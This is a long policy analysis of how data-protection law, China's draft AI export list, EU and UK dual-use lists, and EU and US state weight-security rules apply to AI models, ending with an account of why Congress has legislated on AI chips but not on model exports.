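The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no volume threshold. A company can send personal data to a country whose protections the European Commission has approved. For other countries, including China, it normally needs safeguards such as a standard contract and must check that local law won't undermine them. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data remotely and TikTok had not shown that the data was properly protected there. Under EU law, the regulator treated this remote access as a transfer, even though the data was stored elsewhere.

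Regulators have applied similar rules to DeepSeek's chatbot. In January 2025, Italy ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, after DeepSeek said that European law did not apply to it. South Korea found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a company linked to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. New downloads there stopped in February and resumed in April, after DeepSeek made changes. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent users' data to China.

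The Berlin case is legally less certain than the TikTok one. The EU's data protection board says in its guidance that people who give their own data directly to a foreign company are not making a "transfer" under the GDPR. The rest of the GDPR can still apply, so DeepSeek might have broken it either way. None of these actions stopped a European company from downloading DeepSeek's weights and running them on its own servers, which doesn't require sending prompts to China.

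### Two hospitals

Suppose an American hospital pays a company in China to run a chatbot that summarises doctors' notes. The hospital sends notes on 40 new patients a day. On the 251st day the total passes 10,000 people, and the contract becomes a restricted transaction. The Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* gives a similar example, in which a medical facility hires a Chinese company for IT services.

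The chatbot has to read a note to summarise it, so encrypting the notes in transit is not enough. The hospital would probably have to remove patients' identifying details from the notes before sending them. If the notes contained genomic data on more than 100 patients, the contract would be illegal even with those precautions.

Whether the rule applies depends more on who runs the chatbot than on who built the model. If the Chinese company serves the hospital through a subsidiary incorporated only in the United States, the subsidiary counts as a US person, however much of it the parent owns, and the rule normally doesn't cover the hospital's contract. But the rule does apply if the subsidiary gives its parent, or engineers in China, access to the notes. A Singapore subsidiary would be a covered person. If the hospital downloads a Chinese model and runs it itself, the rule doesn't apply because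 nobody in China gets access to the notes.

Now suppose a Chinese hospital uses a chatbot that an American company runs in Virginia, and that the company is willing to serve it.

| Step | American hospital, provider in China | Chinese hospital, provider in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Before sending notes | US health-privacy law requires a contract protecting the records | Chinese law requires a privacy assessment and usually separate consent |
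| Up to 10,000 patients | Justice Department rule usually does not apply | Standard contract or certificate, unless the data is "important" or the hospital is critical infrastructure |
| More than 10,000 patients | US security requirements apply | Government security assessment |
| Provider stores notes or trains on them | The same US requirements apply | The Chinese contract or assessment limits this; the Justice Department rule does not |
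| Answers come back | No restriction under the Justice Department rule | Usually no US restriction, unless an answer reveals Americans' bulk data or controlled technology |

In both cases the data laws protect patients' information from foreign access, whereas a control on weights would keep a capability from leaving the country. The American company could give the Chinese hospital the best medical model in the world without breaking the Justice Department's rule, as long as the model didn't reveal Americans' data. A model trained only on public chemistry papers might help someone make a weapon even though it contained no personal data.

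The data rule is still a useful legal precedent for controlling services. The Department of Justice refused to distinguish access to data from export of it, calling the two "synonymous" in the national security context. It could do this because the rule is based on IEEPA, whereas the June 2026 order to Anthropic relied on ECRA, which defines an export more narrowly.

IEEPA's exemption for informational materials could block a similar rule for models. The Justice Department reads the exemption as covering only expressive works, not data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". On that reading, most weights would probably not be exempt, even after publication. But courts may not accept that reading. In 2020, two federal judges read the exemption broadly when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok.

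### Are weights a form of data?

Models memorise some of their training text, although training does not normally store a readable copy of each record in the weights. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries. Providers can filter such passages from a hosted model's answers, but someone who has the weights can remove the filters and try to extract training text as often as they like.

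In an example in the Justice Department's rule, the US subsidiary of a Chinese company trains a chatbot on Americans' bulk health data, and the chatbot can reproduce that data when asked. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. Under the rule, this is illegal data brokerage because the subsidiary knew or should have known that customers could use the chatbot to get the data. The department added that licensing a chatbot does not necessarily give access to its training data.

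The same reasoning should apply to a sale of the weights. If a buyer in China can extract bulk records from the weights, the sale gives the buyer access to those records. If nobody can, the weights are better understood as something a company made with the data.

It is less clear how to count the records. Suppose a developer trains a model on the notes of 50,000 patients, and tests show that a buyer could recover notes on 30 of them. A strict reading would count all 50,000, because the rule covers data "in any format", even when encrypted. But the right key recovers everything in an encrypted file, and nothing comparable would recover all 50,000 sets of notes from these weights. Counting only the 30 fits the chatbot example better, and would leave the sale well below the threshold for health data. The developer would still need good tests, because someone else might be able to extract records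 that it could not.

European regulators have disagreed about the same question. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. That December the EU's data protection board was more cautious, saying that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting that data out, directly or through queries, is insignificant. The board's test is more useful because it depends on what someone can recover.

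Treating weights as data would be a poor way to control AI capability. A developer could avoid the restriction by leaving private records out of the training data, and the model might be just as good at writing exploits. The US rule also might not stop a developer from publishing weights that leak medical records, because it covers only commercial deals. Giving the weights away for nothing in return would probably not count as data brokerage, although the patients might have a claim under other privacy laws.

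## What do China, the EU and US states require of model developers?

China has proposed a licence requirement for exporting the most powerful models, much like the one the United States removed in November 2026. The EU and British export lists have no equivalent. The EU and three US states instead regulate how developers protect their models from theft.

### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of restricted exports. China had already added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's US business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The comment period for the new list ended on 15 November. In early December the list was still a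 proposal, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The banned group includes AI that can write malicious code and disguise it well enough to attack critical infrastructure. AI that helps people find software flaws would need only a licence, probably because defenders use it too.

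For a general-purpose model, the licence requirement would cover the model's "core technology". This means its weights, source code and design, along with methods for training it or running it faster. A developer would need a licence if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a recognised measure at the time of export

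The compute threshold of 10^26 matches the one BIS used in ECCN 4E091, but it would have little immediate effect in China. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth of that. The parameter threshold matters more, since four Chinese models had passed it by October, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. It counts all of a model's parameters, not just the active ones, so it covers large models that a compute threshold misses. But a developer could stay under it by limiting a model to 1.9 trillion parameters.

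The ranking condition is the hardest to predict. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and the possible measures include safety, training efficiency and how often people use a model. A cheap, fairly weak model could therefore need a licence because it was popular. A model could also rise from twelfth place to ninth between its developer signing a contract and having to deliver the weights.

The draft also treats some models as sensitive because of their training data. It would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese law, and require a licence for those trained on "important data", the next class down. Both rules would apply even if the data stayed in China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for models if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of their training data. To qualify, the developer must also take security precautions,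 make sure the model doesn't reproduce the data, and show that the data did not substantially improve the model's usefulness for developing core technology in the field concerned.

### Deploying a model and giving access to it

China's commerce ministry treats a hosted model as exported when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model in a foreign data centre is therefore an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or an API is not. The ministry explained this in answers to reporters, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

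The legal reason for this distinction, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, is that a foreign customer of a hosted model never receives the model itself. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, an opinion column, suggests a strategic reason, which is that API customers stay dependent on a Chinese provider, unlike customers who receive the weights. This is plausible, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) places the draft in the context of competition with Washington. But the legal reason is enough to explain the exclusion, since BIS reached a similar conclusion about cloud software in 2014 without any such strategy.

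The exclusion also covers "lightweight" versions of restricted models that run on a user's own device, which doesn't fit the ministry's test because the weights of those versions leave China. The ministry may think compressed models reveal too little to matter. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the ministry has not defined "lightweight" in detail, so a developer can't be sure how large such a model may be.

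Suppose Baidu wants to offer ERNIE 5.0, whose weights it keeps private, to a bank in Singapore. Under the draft, Baidu needs no licence if it runs the model in Beijing and the bank uses an API, but it does need one to install the model on the bank's servers. If Baidu copies the weights to its own data centre in Singapore and serves the bank from there, the copying is an export, but Baidu could get an "automatic licence", a simplified approval for lower-risk cases. The ministry didn't say whether a foreign company's cloud would qualify, which matters to Z.ai because it reaches some customers through Amazon's cloud service.

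The table compares the draft with US rules in force in early December 2026, assuming the model meets one of China's conditions and no barred user or use is involved.

| Case | China's draft | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign customer queries a hosted model | No licence | No general licence requirement |
| A developer sends private weights to a foreign customer | Licence | No licence |
| A developer copies private weights to its own foreign data centre | Automatic licence | No licence |
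| A developer publishes weights for the first time | Automatic licence | No licence |
| Someone sends already published weights abroad | No licence | No licence |

China and the United States normally distinguish between sending a model abroad and letting foreigners use it, although the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic did not. Chinese providers would have clearer guidance than American ones, because their ministry has addressed AI models directly, while BIS's advice concerns ordinary cloud software. But the ministry was explaining a draft in a press statement, so the final rules could differ.

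### Permission to publish

The draft excludes technology that is already public, such as the weights of Kimi K3. A developer publishing a new restricted model would need an automatic licence. The ministry says developers will be able to go ahead once they register, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

Nobody yet knows how long approval under this system would take. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, notes that China has used automatic licences for imported goods since 2004 but has no established procedure for technology. For goods, approval usually takes ten working days. Colville expects officials to monitor open releases rather than obstruct them, because open-source AI is central to Beijing's strategy. But the system would let them delay or block a release.

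It is also unclear which releases would need a licence. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system that helps models run faster. Colville argues that DeepInfer could count as core technology because it supports a DeepSeek model that was then the most used on OpenRouter. That argument depends on whether the ministry accepts OpenRouter's figures as a ranking.

ChinaTalk notes that developers have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final, since anything already public would be exempt. Once the rules are final, Beijing would have some control over how soon foreigners can download the best Chinese models. The argument that US controls are futile relies on Chinese developers continuing to publish. If Beijing held back a model for a year, an American control on similar models could be more useful than the present lag suggests.

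### The registration duty

Exporters of the listed technologies have had to register with the ministry since 16 October, and must do so until the final catalogue takes effect. The duty applies when a Chinese company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can also order registration in other cases. The duty also covers exports that companies had started but not finished by 16 October.

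The exporter must identify the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and estimate the price. The ministry says the purpose of registration is to learn about demand for these exports and guard against risks, and registration is not a licence. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a similar duty.

The rule on foreign control can apply even if no file leaves China. ChinaTalk links the rule to the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese officials used their powers over investment to reverse that deal. Under the new system, the ministry would learn about a similar sale in advance and could later require a licence for it.

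The duty fits some other cases badly. A developer that copies weights to its own server in Frankfurt hasn't sold them, and may not have licensed them to anyone. A developer that publishes weights has no particular recipient to name. ChinaTalk suggests the registration form may have been written with such cases in mind, because it includes a question about exports made without a contract. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) concludes that it is still unsettled which activities companies must register.

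### The EU and British lists

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 requires a licence to export listed goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Neither its list nor Britain's has an entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models, so a company in Paris or London can normally send private weights to a customer in Brazil without an export licence.

Both lists include software "specially designed" to create, control or deliver certain hacking tools. A general model that can write exploits doesn't fit that description, because its developer designed it for many purposes. A model trained only to break into computers and install spyware might fit it, so its developer would have much more reason to apply for a licence.

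The EU and Britain can also control items not on their lists. An exporter may need a licence if it knows, or officials tell it, that an item could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo. These rules resemble the end-use controls in the EAR. They could stop a French developer from sending weights to a foreign nuclear weapons laboratory, but they don't restrict ordinary sales.

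EU law is less clear about hosted models. The regulation defines exports to include making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. Giving a customer in Brazil a password to download the weights would clearly count. Letting the customer query a hosted model probably would not, for the same reason as under BIS's cloud opinions. The question matters little in practice while models are not on the control list.

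### Why there is no common entry

Most items on the EU and British control lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees on controls for weapons and dual-use items. Members apply the controls through their own laws. China is not a member. Russia is, and the group can add an item only if every member agrees. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, disagreements with Russia have held up many proposals. The United States, Britain and several EU countries have responded by adding some items, such as quantum computers, to their national lists without waiting for the group.

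Russia's veto is one obstacle, and the group's criteria for dual-use items are another. Members consider whether buyers can get an item from countries outside the group, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether it can be described clearly and objectively. Model weights do poorly on all three, because China already supplies strong open-weight models, files are easy to send secretly, and training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do.

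Members also have different commercial interests. Most of the leading closed models are American, so a shared control would mainly protect an American lead, while countries without such models would have to help enforce it. The European Commission would probably object to a Wassenaar entry that let the United States choose the trusted recipients, as it did to the AI Diffusion Rule. An agreement limited to models with a specific ability, such as designing biological weapons, would be easier to defend but would need tests that governments trust.

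### Five levels of security

A developer can lose control of its weights without exporting them if someone breaks in or an employee copies the file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways an attacker might steal weights. It also defines five levels of security, each based on the most capable attacker it would probably stop.

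| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state hacking group on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
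| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

When a developer calls its weights secure, anyone can use the scale to ask which attackers it means. Protection that works very well against criminals may fail against an intelligence agency, which can recruit an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery or use software flaws that nobody else knows about.

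To reach the higher levels, a developer has to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access and restrict what can leave the servers. These measures make it harder to run a popular service, which needs copies in many data centres, and slow down researchers who work with the weights every day. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that the fifth level was not yet achievable and that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

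### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. The law presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the Chinese draft. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to developers that offer such models in the EU, wherever they are based.

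A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply. A company that signs it has to say which attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The company also has to keep a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypt those weights, limit and monitor access to them, and have outsiders test its defences. If someone steals the weights in a serious breach, the company normally has to report it to the EU's AI Office within five days.

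An earlier draft of the code named RAND's third security level as the minimum. The final version lets companies set their own security goal, though the attackers it lists are close to those the third level is meant to stop. It doesn't expressly require companies to stop the best state hackers, who are the main concern of American supporters of export controls.

The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This resembles the moving threshold in 4E091, but the code compares the models' abilities directly. If Moonshot published the weights of a more capable model than a French company's private one, the French company could stop applying these measures to its own model. That makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

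Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that hasn't signed the code must still meet the legal duty, but can show in another way that its protection is adequate.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether the threat comes from inside or outside the company.

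The law doesn't set a minimum level of security. A developer could write a framework aimed at stopping criminals, admit that a determined foreign state might succeed, and still comply. Under its voluntary policy, Anthropic similarly introduced stronger security for its most capable models in 2025, but this wasn't meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Developers can also remove details from the published framework to protect their security, which is sensible but makes the framework harder for outsiders to judge.

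California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a model and used it for research, the developer might have no duty under this part of the law to tell the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company large enough to have these duties.

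New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 treated theft of weights as a reportable incident if it clearly raised the risk of critical harm, even before anyone was hurt. Later amendments brought the Act much closer to California's law.

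The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An audit could make promises about weight security more meaningful, because someone outside the company would check whether staff kept them, though it would be less useful if the promises were weak.

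### Terms for defence suppliers

The US government can ask for more when it is the customer. Defence contractors that handle certain sensitive government information must already follow a federal security standard and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Because these terms protect the government's information, they would probably cover a model that a contractor trained on restricted military data, but not the weights of a commercial model that the Pentagon used only through an API.

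Congress addressed that gap in the defence act it passed in December 2025. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as tampering, disloyal employees and theft. The Pentagon can then put the framework's requirements into its contracts. S. 5601, a Senate bill on security terms for defence suppliers, was still a proposal in early December 2026.

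Contracts can set a higher standard than a general law because a company that finds the terms too expensive can decline the work. For the same reason, they don't protect the weights of a developer that doesn't sell to the Pentagon. A supplier might also build a secure copy of its model for the military and leave the commercial copy on less secure servers. If the two copies have the same weights, a thief could get them by stealing the commercial copy.

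### Security without export licences

Security duties protect against theft better than export licences do, because a thief would ignore a licence requirement. They also protect a model from domestic criminals as well as foreign spies, without anyone needing to know the attacker's nationality. Their value depends on how much protection they require, and none of the EU or US state rules clearly requires enough to stop a leading national government.

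The California and EU rules don't restrict the sale of weights. California's provision covers "unauthorized" transfers, so a developer could sell its weights to a company in Shanghai without breaking it, as long as the developer followed its own framework. The EU code would require the developer to protect the weights in transit, but would not by itself let officials block the sale. After the sale, the safety of the weights would depend largely on the buyer's own security.

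The EU and California security rules also don't require developers to get a government's permission before publishing model weights. The EU code's security measures apply only until the weights are public, and California's framework deals with unreleased weights. Other safety duties may still give a developer reasons not to publish a dangerous model.

These requirements also don't prevent foreigners from using a hosted model. A developer could reach RAND's fifth security level and still sell API access to a front company for a foreign military. Stronger security might make hosted access and distillation more attractive to that military, because the weights would be harder to steal.

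## Why has Congress acted on chips and not on models?

Congress is about to tighten the law on AI chips, but it has never passed an export control on AI models and has seldom considered one. The same statute and mostly the same committees could deal with both, so neither the statute nor the committee structure explains the difference.

### What the defence bill would do

On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that this was the last approval the bills needed from congressional leaders. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so a measure attached to one is very likely to become law. As of Eastland's report on 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

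The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track AI chips sent abroad. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. US officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and then apply American controls to those countries' companies. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. A version that lawmakers circulated in November would have made the ban permanent, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

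Among other precise limits on chips, the Senate's original text of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would bar licences for those with a TPP of 21,000 or more. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it would be barred. The H200, which the Trump administration has let some Chinese companies buy, has a TPP of about 15,800. BIS could eventually license it, but would have to send the application to two congressional committees at least 30 days beforehand.

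That text did not ban renting chips from abroad. By July the bill required Commerce to certify that sales of less advanced chips would not help unauthorised parties use them remotely, according to a summary by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026), the bill's lead sponsor. In November the White House added provisions on Chinese access through overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland says the version cleared in December includes such provisions. They would give the Commerce Department's November rule on rented chips some support in statute, which lawyers had said it lacked.

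According to reports from before the final text came out, none of the three bills would require a licence to export weights or to let foreigners use a hosted model. The remote-access language could still affect hosted models if it is broad, because a query also uses the chips that run the model. The other AI provisions in the defence bill that the House passed in July include a system for reporting faults in the Pentagon's own AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

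### A year of delay for the chip bills

A similar effort failed in 2025. That October the Senate voted 77 to 20 for a defence bill that included the Gain AI Act (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2025, *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process*). The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced AI chips to China. The House version of the bill lacked it, and negotiators left it out of the final version, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025). Nvidia had led the lobbying against the act, with White House support. Banks, who also sponsored the act, later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

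Banks and Senator Elizabeth Warren reworked the proposal into the Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved its own version in January 2026, by 42 votes to 2 according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (Axios, 2026) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed it. The committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March and the Match Act in April.

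In July senators put all three into the manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes to the defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). But the Senate failed to begin debate on the bill. Democrats objected to its cost and to the war with Iran, not to the chip measures. The House passed its own defence bill without comparable provisions. In September *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (Roll Call, 2026) described the whole package as stuck until after the November elections.

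On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Beijing denied the espionage claim. Huang admitted an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, so the bills' sponsors could cite the scandal as a reason to act.

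The scandal probably helped the bills through the last stage, but they already had near-unanimous committee votes and a place in the Senate package. Democrats also won both chambers on 3 November, and within a week the White House was editing the AI Overwatch Act, on which it had taken no public position in July. These events came too close together to tell how much each mattered.

### Bills that dealt with models

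The table lists the main bills that could have affected foreign access to models or the copying of models, and the main bill on developers' safety practices.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Aim | Furthest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act (2024) | McCaul, Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi, Wild | License exports of dangerous AI systems | House committee, 43–3 |
| Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act (2025) | Hawley | Ban AI exports to China and imports from it | Sent to a Senate committee |
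| Remote Access Security Act | Lawler | License remote use of controlled items | Passed the House, 369–22 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (2026) | Huizenga, Moolenaar | Punish distillation | House committee, 43–0 |
| BLADE Act (2026) | Hagerty, Kim, Scott, Cortez Masto | Punish distillation | Sent to a Senate committee |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Trahan, Obernolte | Audits and safety reports | Introduced in the House |

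The ENFORCE Act came closest to a licensing law for models. It would have amended ECRA to let BIS require licences to export AI systems that posed a serious risk to national security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. It would also have let BIS restrict Americans' work with foreigners on such systems. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in May 2024, but the full House never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

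Ten days later BIS created a control on closed weights, ECCN 4E091, under the existing statute. BIS evidently thought it could control them without the ENFORCE Act. The Act would have made that power explicit, which might have discouraged lawsuits.

Senator Josh Hawley's bill, introduced later that month, would have banned exports of AI technology to China regardless of how capable a model was or whether a Chinese company could download an equally good one.

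Since then Congress has paid more attention to copying. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the model-theft bill, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports. It approved the Match Act in the same session, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*. Of the two bills, only the Match Act is now in the defence package.

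The *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act, is a Senate bill with the same purpose. Under it, the Commerce Department would publish a list of foreign companies that distil American models and anyone who supplies them with fraudulent accounts, according to PolicyRisk's *BLADE Act*. Developers could share information with the department in confidence. In November, lawmakers also circulated wording from this bill as a possible addition to the defence bill, but Eastland does not mention it among the measures that got through. Scott, whose approval the chip bills needed, is a sponsor of the BLADE Act.

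The FRONTIER Act addresses domestic safety. It grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. The draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The FRONTIER Act took its audits and transparency reports from that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, tried to add language on model containment, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

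Trahan published a revised outline in November that would generally let states keep laws at least as protective as the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. None of the reported provisions would regulate which foreigners may receive a model's weights or use it over the internet, so a developer that passed every audit could still sell access to a customer in Shanghai.

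Anthropic's draft bill has the same limit. Anthropic had been circulating it privately in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Such an order would presumably block access for Americans as well as foreigners. The reported terms do not include an export licence.

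### What the president did instead

The Trump administration has mostly tried to sell American AI abroad. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, with government help on financing and diplomacy. A general licence requirement for models would slow these sales unless it exempted most friendly countries.

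The president's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system for the most advanced models. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to trusted partners. Agencies use classified tests to decide which models qualify. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The final order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or advance approval for developing, releasing or distributing a model.

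That denial applies only to the order itself. The Commerce Department kept its existing powers under ECRA, and ten days later it used them to require a licence for Anthropic's models. When it withdrew the requirement at the end of June, it said it "reserves the right to reevaluate", according to Lau and colleagues.

The administration handled OpenAI more informally, asking it to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, and OpenAI did so. Such a request can delay foreign access as effectively as a licence requirement, at least for a few weeks. But there were no published criteria for OpenAI to meet and no licence that foreign customers could apply for.

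### How well do the usual explanations fit?

One common explanation is that nobody has agreed on what to regulate. Lawmakers could write 21,000 TPP into a bill because a chip's speed is easy to measure and rarely changes after it leaves the factory. Models have no equally good measure, as the problems with 4E091's compute threshold show, and the June executive order avoided choosing a public one. But the ENFORCE Act largely avoided this problem by describing the dangers and leaving BIS to work out the technical details, and California and New York have passed laws on the largest models despite the same difficulty. The lack of a good measure would make a federal law cruder but doesn't prevent Congress from passing one, and we can only guess whether it has deterred lawmakers.

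The idea that constitutional doubts kept Congress from acting on models is also mostly conjecture. Those doubts are a serious reason not to require licenses for publishing weights, because courts might treat that as licensing speech. They are a weaker reason not to require a license for a private sale of weights to one foreign company, and only three members of the House committee voted against the ENFORCE Act. In June 2026 four House members raised legal doubts about the order to Anthropic, but they asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the statute. An unclear statute would usually give Congress a reason to write a better one.

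The evidence of industry opposition is much better, but nearly all of it concerns chips. Nvidia helped defeat the Gain AI Act. In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, urged congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. It argued that foreign customers would trust American technology less if government control over it even appeared to be growing. The same argument applies at least as well to a licence for models, so these companies would probably oppose one.

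Yet opposition from companies didn't keep the chip bills out of the defence package in 2026, and Anthropic even lobbied for tighter limits on chips. Company opposition also doesn't easily explain why the distillation bills have lagged behind, since leading developers have complained loudly about distillation.

A broad AI law has been harder to pass because jurisdiction over AI is split among many committees. The White House's proposals of March 2026 fell under at least twelve, according to Mondaq's *White House Releases Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that after the November elections some Democrats proposed a special committee on AI, and incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction. This split could well slow the FRONTIER Act.

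Committee jurisdiction does not explain the lack of export controls on models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the ENFORCE Act, the model-theft bill and all three chip bills. In the Senate, the AI Overwatch and BLADE Acts both went to the Banking Committee. A bill to license weights could follow the same route as a bill to license chips.

The remaining explanation is that Congress doesn't need to act because the executive can act on models without a new statute, as the 2025 rule on weights, the letter to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI show. This may have made legislation seem less urgent. But the executive can also control chips without a new law, and Congress is legislating on those anyway. Some members also quickly challenged the department's order on models, and there is little sign that members were content to leave models to the department.

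The more important difference may be that lawmakers wanted to reverse a particular decision about chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Warren argued in September that Congress should set AI export policy by law rather than leave it to talks between the administration and China. The AI Overwatch Act would do this by banning some sales and giving Congress advance notice of others.

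Congress had no similar target in models, because Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese companies and most developers of closed models don't give customers their weights. Even the groups pressing for stricter controls were not asking for a licence requirement for models. On 17 June, while the order to Anthropic was still in force, more than 20 national security experts and advocates sent congressional leaders five requests for the defence bill, according to FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026). Three were about the sale, tracking and remote use of chips, and one was about chipmaking equipment. The only request about models was for penalties for distillation.

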